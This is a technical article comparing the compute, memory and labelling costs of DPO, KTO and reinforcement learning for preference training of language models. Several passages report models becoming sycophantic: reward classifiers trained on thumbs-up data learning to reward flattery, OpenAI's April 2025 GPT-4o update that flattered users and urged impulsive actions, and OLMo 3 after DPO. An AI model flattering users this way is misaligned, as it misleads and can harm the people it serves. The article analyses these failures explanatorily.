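Training a parameter takes far more memory than storing it. In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. An 8-billion-parameter network therefore needs 128 GB during training and 16 GB when frozen.

The table assumes that every network has 8 billion parameters.

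| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| Offline DPO with cached reference scores | Policy | None | 128 GB |

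The responses in offline DPO never change, so the developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, cache two log-probabilities for each comparison and remove the model from memory. PPO and GRPO can't do this because they need reference scores for responses generated during training.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results a network keeps while it calculates gradients. Activations take more memory as the length and number of responses grow. The totals also leave out the memory for generating text, which PPO, GRPO and online DPO need. Training RLHF's reward model takes another 128 GB, but this doesn't add to the peak because it happens in an earlier stage.

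DPO saves a lot of memory compared with PPO that uses a full-sized value model. Compared with GRPO, it saves only 10%, or 20% if the reference model's outputs are cached. It saves nothing if a program replaces GRPO's reward model and DPO keeps its reference model loaded. PPO's extra networks can also be smaller than the policy, which reduces DPO's saving. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports using an 8-billion-parameter value model to train a 405-billion-parameter policy. At 16 bytes per parameter, that value model needs 128 GB, whereas one as large as the policy would need about 6,500 GB.

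### Running time

The bigger saving is usually in time. DPO trains on text that already exists, so the network can process every token of a response in parallel. Generating a response of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, and each step reads the model's weights from memory again. Developers generate many responses at once so that each read serves all of them, but a batch isn't complete until its longest response ends.

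*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows how much this depends on length. It describes two Cantonese models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, each trained in a short and a long stage of reinforcement learning. In the short stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. In the long stage, it took 81% and 87%. The larger model's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and accounted for most of the waiting.

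Reinforcement learning on the two models used 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together used 327 GPU-hours.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives separate figures for DPO and reinforcement learning on four models. "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models answer directly.

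| Model | DPO, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning: updating the policy | Reinforcement learning: generating responses | Reinforcement learning total relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 times |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 times |
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 times |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 times |

Generation also accounts for some of the hours spent on updating the policy, because the processors assigned to updates were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for responses.

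These ratios overstate how much computing a developer would save by replacing RLHF with DPO. The reinforcement learning in both reports rewarded answers that a program could check, and developers often continue this kind of training for as long as scores improve. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model this way for about 5 days, and later for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. RLHF with a reward model may run for far fewer steps and on shorter responses. Generating the responses for a DPO dataset also takes computing, though developers can reuse the dataset in many runs.

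Developers run DPO many times. The Olmo 3 developers needed about 18 hours to try a full range of learning rates, with 64 GPUs for each run. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the four final DPO runs took 1,947 of 67,269 GPU-hours, and development took the other 97%. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of how DPO's best settings change with model size, used 1,578 GPU-hours to train versions of Qwen3 8B and another 500 to evaluate them.

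Online DPO, the version that roughly matched GRPO in tests by Lanchantin and colleagues, loses much of the time saving because it has to generate responses throughout training. Their semi-online version is a compromise that can generate responses for several updates at once, and the processors spend less time waiting for each other.

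## Are good-or-bad labels cheaper than comparisons?

Good-or-bad labels are cheap when users volunteer them, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up button, but these labels have biases that comparisons would partly cancel. When a developer pays people to judge responses, there is little evidence that good-or-bad labels cost less than comparisons. The most relevant timing studies, mostly of search results, find that comparing two items takes less time than rating both, and people tend to agree more on comparisons.

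### KTO with less data

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary labels as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences. A developer can use a rating of a response a user has already received, without generating a second response for comparison. The original idea behind KTO was that more labels would make up for the weaker signal in each one.

Two experiments tested whether KTO needs both halves of a pair. In the first, the researchers trained Llama 7B after discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples and keeping all the undesirable ones. At the extreme, there was one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, and they raised the weight on desirable examples to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did at least as well as DPO trained on the full data. Discarding 90% of the desirable examples reduced the total number of examples by 45%, because desirable examples made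 up half the data.

The second experiment trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a public dataset that often has several responses to a prompt. One version of KTO used only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's response over the target response for supervised fine-tuning, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Win rate | Interval |
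|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before this training | 52.5% | 48.8–56.2% |
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |
| Mistral's own Instruct model | 62.1% | 59.0–65.2% |

The intervals for DPO and both versions of KTO overlap. With one response per prompt, KTO's lead over DPO is 3.1 points, about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The result is good evidence that KTO can learn from much less data than the full set, but weak evidence that it then beats DPO.

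Neither experiment measured the cost of labelling, because nobody gave a binary label in either. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the labels by splitting existing comparisons, as in their other tests, and they call the assumption behind this naive. Even in the one-response version, each label depended on whether the response had won or lost against another response the labeller had also read. Someone who saw only the losing response might have called it good.

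### What binary labels reveal about order

Suppose people label two responses to the same prompt separately, and a share p of all responses is good. If the labels are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and we can tell from them which response is better only when they differ.

| Share of good responses | Labels differ | Both good | Both bad | Labels needed for 1,000 ordered pairs |
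|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 4,000 |
| 80% | 32% | 64% | 4% | 6,250 |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 1% | 11,100 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 90% | 0.3% | 21,100 |

A thousand comparisons without ties would give a thousand ordered pairs. As a model improves and more of its responses count as good, binary labels give less information about which responses are best, unless the developer raises the standard for "good".

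The independence assumption favours binary labels because some prompts are easier than others, so two responses to the same prompt get different labels less often than it implies. If all responses to half the prompts are good and 80% of responses to the other half are good, then 90% are good overall, but the labels differ for only 16% of pairs, compared with 18% under independence.

A dataset can realistically have a high share of good responses. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated responses from Alpaca 7B, an early and fairly weak chat model, on a scale from 1 to 7, and about 80% scored above 4. If scores above 4 were labelled good and the rest bad, the two responses would get different labels in about a third of pairs. Even on the seven-point scale, people gave both responses the same rating 40.8% of the time.

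Binary labels are worth more than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. KTO doesn't need ordered pairs, so it can still learn from two responses that are both good. Binary labels also contain information that comparisons lack. If a user asks for the dose of a medicine and both answers are dangerously wrong, a comparison still makes one of them the chosen response, while binary labels can mark both as undesirable.

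### How long each judgement takes

In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) timed six Microsoft employees judging web pages retrieved for 51 search queries. The employees took a median of 6.33 seconds to rate a page on a five-point scale and 2.87 seconds to pick the better of two. All six were faster at comparing.

Assessors were that fast partly because the preferred page stayed on the screen after each comparison and a new page replaced the other, so they usually had only one unfamiliar page to look at. The median time was still only 3.89 seconds when a page appeared for the first time, but the page next to it was usually familiar.

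Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, got a different result with crowd workers, who were less practised. They timed reading and deciding separately. Workers decided slightly faster when comparing two pages (1.8 seconds) than when rating one (2.6 seconds), but reading took far longer than deciding. In total, rating one page on a three-point scale took 24.2 seconds on average, and comparing two pages took 34.2.

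The single rating is therefore faster, but it covers only one page. Rating two pages would take 48.5 seconds, so a comparison saves about 30%. The difference is larger per ordered pair. If half of all pages are good, two binary labels at this speed produce one ordered pair for every 97 seconds of work. If 90% are good, it takes 269 seconds. (A simple yes or no might be quicker than a three-point rating, but most of the time goes on reading.)

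These figures suggest that a developer who pays labellers might do better to collect comparisons even for KTO. Splitting each 34-second comparison into one good and one bad label would give two training examples at 17 seconds each, compared with 24 seconds for a separate rating. But the split labels would be relative, so they would lose the main advantage of separate ratings, which is that a labeller can mark both responses bad.

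A study of text had a similar result. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, report an experiment with 360 people, written up in 2022. Participants judged summaries of news articles or colour changes to photographs, and the software used their answers to improve its next attempt. Rating one summary on a slider took about as long as comparing two, so comparing was faster per summary. Rating one photograph took longer than comparing two. As in Microsoft's experiment, repetition probably sped up the comparisons, because each person judged many summaries of the same article and, after the first few rounds, the software always included its best attempt so far.

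Responses from current chatbots can be much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. Comparing them and also marking the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% more. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, which produced an average of 10.4 training pairs per item instead of one. Once someone has read two long responses, asking them for more detail may save more money than asking for less, although a language model partly wrote most of the extra pairs.

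The experiment didn't measure how long people take to judge a single response. If reading takes up nearly all the time, a good-or-bad label would take about half as long as a comparison. Labelling both responses in a pair would then take about as long as comparing them, but would show which is better in at most half of pairs.

Developers may choose a format for prompt diversity as well as speed. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models and, according to *Llama 2* (2023), chose them over other schemes mainly to get the most diverse set of prompts.

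### How consistently people judge

A cheap label is less useful if another person would often give a different one. Hui and Berberich measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three grades: not relevant, relevant, highly relevant | 0.17 |
| The same grades merged into relevant or not | 0.27 |
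| Comparison without ties | 0.50 |
| Comparison with ties allowed | 0.25 |

Workers agreed clearly more on comparisons than on the merged binary grades only when they had to choose between the two pages. When ties were allowed, agreement was about the same. Hui and Berberich found that workers hardly agreed at all on whether two pages were tied (kappa 0.07), and suggest that each worker had a different idea of how large a difference should count. Binary labels may have the same weakness, since each person has to decide how good is good enough.

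The gap was smaller among the Microsoft employees, who had experience judging web pages. With their five grades merged into "bad" and "not bad", two employees agreed 83% of the time, but chance would give 68% because only a fifth of the pages were bad. For comparisons, they agreed about 74% of the time, against 44% by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.47 for the binary grades and 0.55 for comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several other studies of search results in which comparisons produced better agreement.

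For responses from language models, Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons contradict each other in about 60% of cases. They collected the two kinds of judgement independently for the same 500 pairs and converted the ratings into an order. The figure sounds alarming, but most of the conflicts involve a tie:

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods prefer the same response | 27.3% |
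| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% |
| One gives a tie, the other a preference | 45.0% |
| The methods prefer opposite responses | 14.2% |

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority vote of three others. They gave half a mark when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so much of the inconsistency between the two formats may be ordinary disagreement between people.

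The label format affected the resulting models, but the better format depended on the test. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. The training data had nearly twice as many comparisons as ratings, so the larger gain in the first test may not come from the format alone.

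Even when people disagree, a developer doesn't always need to pay several of them to judge each item. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with comparisons that three people had each judged. They trained one reward model only on pairs with unanimous verdicts and another on every pair, using one of the three verdicts picked at random. On new pairs with unanimous verdicts, both models were about 71% accurate, up from 67% before training. The judges chose the more engaging response, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

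### Free ratings from users

The strongest economic argument for KTO is that users of a popular chatbot rate its responses for free. Users can also supply comparisons for free. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers products that show two responses and ask the user which is better. It names the lack of quality control as the main problem, and proposes estimating how attentive each user is and filtering out careless choices. Comparisons still require a second response and more of the user's time, whereas a user can give a thumbs-up to a response the product was going to show anyway.

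*CharacterFlywheel* describes in unusual detail how useful such ratings are. It covers the development of 15 versions, based on Llama 3.1, of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from comparisons by trained annotators. Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback.

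Only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up were reliable enough to use. In a small study, both correlated closely with the main reward model, so a thumbs-up contains information about quality. The lack of a reliable thumbs-down classifier matters for KTO, which needs undesirable examples as well as desirable ones.

Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in online reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

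- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, but did give one to the final answer. The classifier therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up reactions often came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the classifier learned to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier could score well by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.
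- The classifier paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response.

Meta instead used the predictions as extra scores when choosing which of several generated responses to keep for supervised fine-tuning. This limited how far the model could exploit errors in the predictions. Nie and colleagues were also wary after version 12, which won 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations according to one reward model but reduced users' depth of engagement by 2.9%. They attribute the drop to overfitting the reward model, so it isn't direct evidence against thumbs-up data.

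### What Meta's experience implies for KTO

Meta trained these characters with supervised fine-tuning, a small DPO stage for urgent fixes to safety and style, and then online training, first with online DPO and later with GRPO. In a test on users, GRPO increased breadth of engagement by 1.52% compared with online DPO. Meta isn't reported to have used KTO for these characters.

The finding about direct optimisation doesn't necessarily apply to KTO. Online reinforcement learning can exploit a classifier's errors, whereas standard KTO trains only on responses that users rated. It would still learn from the biases in those ratings.

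Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's clarifying questions and 80% of its final answers are good. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good questions and 5% of the good answers, and a thumbs-down to 5% of the bad examples of either kind. Every 1,000 questions then get 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, while every 1,000 answers get 40 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. If desirable and undesirable examples had equal weights, KTO would discourage clarifying questions in general, because only 44% of their ratings are positive, even though the questions are good as often as the answers. Raising the weight on all desirable examples could correct this, but it would also lower the standard for final answers.

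Comparisons avoid much of this problem because both responses follow the same conversation, so the activity, the user's earlier mood and the point in the conversation can't explain why one response won. People may still prefer the more flattering response, but it no longer gets a better label merely because it appeared when users were more inclined to click thumbs-up. A KTO developer who knows which differences in context matter could partly correct for them by weighting examples, as Jung and colleagues do for prompts in their log-loss method.

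### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

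OpenAI's first explanation, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it explained more fully that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company defending such data in general because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

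We can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The programmer Simon Willison highlights OpenAI's early assessment that changes that looked beneficial on their own may have caused the problem together.

User feedback misled OpenAI a second time before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because tests on users gave favourable results, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both the training signal and the test measured users' immediate reactions, so the test was unlikely to catch a model that pleased people too much.

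OpenAI isn't reported to have used KTO for the update either, so the episode is evidence about the ratings, not about KTO's loss. If users approve of flattery, a thumbs-up marks it as desirable whichever method is used to train on it. KTO could make the effect stronger than a log-loss classifier would, because its loss keeps favouring any response that most raters like. A developer using KTO on user ratings would therefore still need something else to correct for users' biases, such as paid labels from trained annotators.

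## What does a judgement cost, and who makes it now?

A human comparison costs from about 30 cents to more than $10, while a language model can make one for about a cent. Models now make most of the judgements in published DPO data, and some datasets use no judge at all. Replacing people with a model therefore cuts labelling costs far more than replacing RLHF with DPO or KTO does.

### Published prices

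Developers rarely publish what they pay labellers, so most figures come from research projects. The firmest is from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reports paying crowdworkers $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each. At the workers' rate of $21 an hour, 30 cents pays for 51 seconds of work.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, worked from price lists instead. Google Cloud's labelling service charged about 11 cents for every 50 words, which comes to 67 cents for a Reddit post and two summaries. This covers only the reading. For GPT-4, OpenAI charged by the token. Each prompt had 830 tokens and the model's explanation had 61, and the estimate allows for asking twice with the order of the summaries swapped:

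2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human comparison costs $1.30. They divided a 2022 crowdwork bill of at least $60,000 by the number of samples it paid for. Their AI price of one to two cents covers writing the conversation and both responses, as well as 32 votes on which response is better. Lambert gives a wider range for human comparisons in 2026.

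| Source | Human comparison | AI comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | $0.30 | $0.006 | Actual spending, general instructions |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | Price lists, short summaries |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019 | Human price from a 2022 bill, AI price from token rates |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | General estimate |

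Specialists cost more, but the best-documented specialist dataset has no published price. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software for code. The report on its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), says that pay depended on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but gives no amounts. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour, the 419 seconds that people took to compare two long responses in the study of marked passages would cost $58.

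A usable label also costs more than a single judgement. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of what "they" refers to in a sentence, crowdworkers cost 41 cents per example, but the researchers had to discard more than half of the work, which raised the price to 93 cents per usable example. Local students, at 69 cents, were cheaper in the end. NVIDIA paid three to five people to judge every HelpSteer3 pair, so its 40,476 comparisons took at least 121,000 judgements. For each pair, it kept the three judgements that agreed best, and it dropped the pair if even those differed widely. The dataset's very high agreement score (a weighted kappa of 0.89) partly reflects this filtering.

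### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

The budget below compares the cost of 100,000 pairwise judgements with that of 200,000 binary labels, one for each response in every pair. It covers only one judgement per item and includes nothing for discarded work.

Published prices for binary labels on chatbot responses are hard to find, so the table uses three assumed ones. The lowest comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), in which people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each. The comments are much shorter than most chatbot responses. The second assumes a binary label costs half as much as a comparison because there is half as much to read. The third uses timings from Hui and Berberich's study, where rating one web page took 71% as long as comparing two.

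| Purchase | Price each | Total | Status of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human comparisons, simple task | $0.30 | $30,000 | Paid in 2023 |
| 100,000 human comparisons, central estimate | $1.30 | $130,000 | Estimated from a 2022 bill |
| 100,000 AI comparisons | $0.01 | $1,000 | Upper end of Lambert's 2026 figure |
| 200,000 human binary labels, as for short comments | $0.083 | $16,600 | Assumed |
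| 200,000 human binary labels, half the price of a comparison | $0.65 | $130,000 | Assumed |
| 200,000 human binary labels, 71% of the price of a comparison | $0.92 | $184,000 | Assumed |
| 200,000 AI binary labels, as for short comments | $0.001 | $200 | Assumed |

The $16,600 figure represents a smaller saving than it seems to, because the fair comparison is with the $30,000 in the first row, which is also for short, simple texts. With three labellers per item, as in HelpSteer3, the central estimate for human comparisons rises to $390,000.

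### How AI feedback became the usual source

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that developers took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. UltraFeedback, released that October, supplied much of the data. GPT-4 rated several responses to each prompt, and developers typically used the highest-rated response as the chosen one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the "DPO revolution".

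Most of the teams that took up DPO could not afford to buy human comparisons. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. The vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early batches. A team also needs its training and testing systems ready before the first batch arrives, or the data goes stale.

Tülu 3 used AI feedback on a larger scale. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tülu 3's developers started with 271,000 prompts, collected responses from a pool of strong models and had GPT-4o score them. The top-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen response. The scoring cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt. One human comparison per prompt, at $1.30 each, would have cost $352,000.

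The best evidence that AI labels can replace human ones comes from Lee and colleagues, because they kept the responses the same and changed only the judge. They trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then used each to train a language model with reinforcement learning. People preferred the two language models equally often on summaries and on helpful dialogue. In the harmlessness task, people rated 88% of responses harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices between summaries less accurately (74% against 79%). The experiment didn't use DPO, and the models are several generations old.

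Banerjee and colleagues used DPO, after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, to compare human and synthetic data at equal budgets. For general helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every shared budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data with all three base models, though its benefit levelled off after the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, not Olmo 3 7B. It never caught up on summaries. Small amounts of human data even did harm. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human pairs and recovered only with about 6,000.

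This experiment compares whole datasets, so it can't isolate the effect of the judge. The synthetic responses came from a recent model, while some of the human datasets contain responses from much older and weaker models. Supervised fine-tuning would have taught the model being trained to imitate whichever responses it was given. Another language model judged the comparisons used to calculate the win rates. In a sample of only 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with one researcher on 72% and with another on 76%, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 80%.

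### What people still check

In a pipeline like Tülu 3's, a language model judges the individual pairs. People choose the prompts, write the model's instructions and compare a small sample of its verdicts with their own. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66%). That supports using GPT-4 in place of a typical crowdworker, but it is little evidence that GPT-4 can judge expert tasks, because a crowdworker would judge those poorly.

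The largest developers still buy human judgements. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring specialists to label data even though they had the strongest models. Lambert reports that such companies see human preference data as a competitive advantage, which explains why they publish so little about it. In a 2026 Interconnects podcast, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, he guesses that some human preference data is still used but that synthetic data has a much bigger role.

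*RLTHF* (2025) proposes that companies adapting a model to a specialised task send people only the hard cases and leave the rest to an AI judge. It argues that the examples that are difficult for an AI judge are often the ones that matter most. Simply mixing human and AI labels has worked less well. Lee and colleagues gained nothing by adding AI labels to human ones. Banerjee and colleagues tried five ways of splitting $13,000 between the two sources, and on average the mixtures did no better than the better source alone. Neither team selected difficult cases for people, so these results don't count against *RLTHF*'s proposal.

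### Delta learning: pairs that nobody judges

Delta learning, which supplied half of OLMo 3's preference data, uses no judge. Geng and colleagues generated every chosen response with a small model and every rejected response with an even smaller one from the same family, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better response.

The chosen response can be worse than what the model in training can already write. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. DPO had trained the model to add headings because the chosen response had more of them, and nothing in the pairs set a limit.

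The main test started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B and used the same prompts as the original Tülu 3 data.

| Preference data | Judge | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | None | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | None | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | None | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, relabelled | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
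| Original Tülu 3 data | GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best unjudged dataset matched the judged one, since a lead of 0.4 points is too small to call a win, and generating its responses took about 6% of the computing. GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs with the rule that the larger model's response wins, so DPO did just as well overall with labels that GPT-4o would have reversed about a fifth of the time. The judge helped on one test, raising the truthfulness score from 57.7 to 62.4.

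A simplified theory gives some idea of why this works. Suppose that a student and two teachers are linear classifiers, and let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the correct one, so that α = 1 means perfect accuracy. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of that push is

(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²)

Teachers at 0.5 and 0.2 are right 67% and 56% of the time, and a student at 0.9 is right 86% of the time. The useful push is then 0.3 × 0.19, or 0.057, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' own mistakes also push the student, but with many dimensions they mostly point in directions unrelated to the student's mistakes. In the formula, the useful push shrinks towards zero as the student approaches perfection.

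Delta learning doesn't work with every pair of models. When Geng and colleagues paired Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B or 14B version, the student ended up worse than it started. Both responses were far better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both, as in the likelihood displacement described earlier. Results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The researchers measured those gaps with GPT-4o, so a developer choosing a good pair of models may still need a judge for a sample of responses, though not for the whole dataset.

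### Errors copied from the judge

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If people choose the wrong response on 25% of pairs, at random, a majority vote of nine people is right 95% of the time. If a model is wrong on 25% of pairs because it always picks the longer response, a majority vote of nine of its judgements is still wrong on the same 25%, and the policy learns to write longer responses.

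Using several different models as judges helps less than using the same number of independent judges, because the models' errors are correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that this can leave a panel with only a small effective number of votes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula gives 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.5), so 32 judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

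Some biases are easy to find and correct. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the largest PaLM 2 model still chose the same position on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. Asking twice, once in each order, and averaging the answers corrects this but doubles the price. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues list this preference among the weaknesses of GPT-4-labelled sets such as UltraFeedback. They also list GPT-4's 86% accuracy on RewardBench, a test for judges, and OpenAI's restrictions on commercial use of its models' output.

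OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO, which showed that removing the judge doesn't remove the bias. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about building OLMo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) also mention models that called themselves ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and problems caused by a bias towards length. The price of a label doesn't include the testing needed to find such faults.

Human datasets have faults too. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human source did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the topics.

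### Algorithm or labeller?

The central estimate for 100,000 human comparisons is $130,000. Switching from RLHF to DPO does not change that cost if both use the same comparisons. Switching to KTO and paying for two binary labels per pair costs $130,000 to $184,000 under the assumptions that fit chatbot responses. Labelling only one response per prompt would halve that. Asghari and colleagues' most efficient form of RLHF reduced the number of labels tenfold, which would still leave a cost of $13,000. A model makes all 100,000 comparisons for about $1,000, and with delta learning the judging costs almost nothing.

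RLHF can make these savings too, since a reward model can learn from AI labels and, in principle, from delta pairs. Developers can also train a reward model on the free user ratings that KTO can use.

The algorithm may still affect how well cheap labels work. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested a method that needs only a hundredth of the usual labels. A small classifier uses the language model's internal activations to label the rest of the data. With IPO, people preferred the resulting model in 76% of comparisons with one trained on all 50,000 original labels. DPO was the training method most sensitive to label errors.

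When a model does the labelling, computing can easily cost more than the labels. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, DPO on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* would cost about $570, while reinforcement learning would cost about $19,500. A developer who uses AI feedback would save far more on computing than on labels by choosing DPO.

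## Which developers have trained models with DPO?

Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI released the first widely used DPO models in autumn 2023, and Meta, NVIDIA, Mistral and others followed. In 2026, DPO was still common in small models and in fully open ones, whose developers publish their data as well as their weights. For most of the largest models with published training recipes, developers had switched to reinforcement learning, often combined with on-policy distillation, a newer method.

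### Models trained with DPO

The table lists the main published examples. For most models before 2026, it draws on Lambert's lecture and the slides *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). For later models, it draws on the developers' own reports. SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.

| Date | Model and developer | Form of DPO | Source of the labels | Stages in order |
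|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Zephyr, Hugging Face | Offline | GPT-4 | SFT, DPO |
| Nov 2023 | Tülu 2, Allen Institute for AI | Offline | GPT-4 | SFT, DPO |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, Meta | New responses in each round | People | SFT, DPO, repeated for six rounds |
| Nov 2024 | Tülu 3, Allen Institute for AI | Offline, length-normalised | GPT-4o | SFT, DPO, RL |
| July 2025 | SmolLM3, Hugging Face | Offline, on written-out reasoning | Language models | SFT, DPO |
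| Nov 2025 | LFM2, Liquid AI | Semi-online, length-normalised | Language models | SFT, DPO, RL |
| Nov 2025 | OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Allen Institute for AI | Offline | GPT-4.1 for about half, no judge for the rest | SFT, DPO, RL |
| Dec 2025 | Nemotron 3, NVIDIA | Offline, mixed with a loss on single responses | A generative reward model | One preference stage in a longer recipe |
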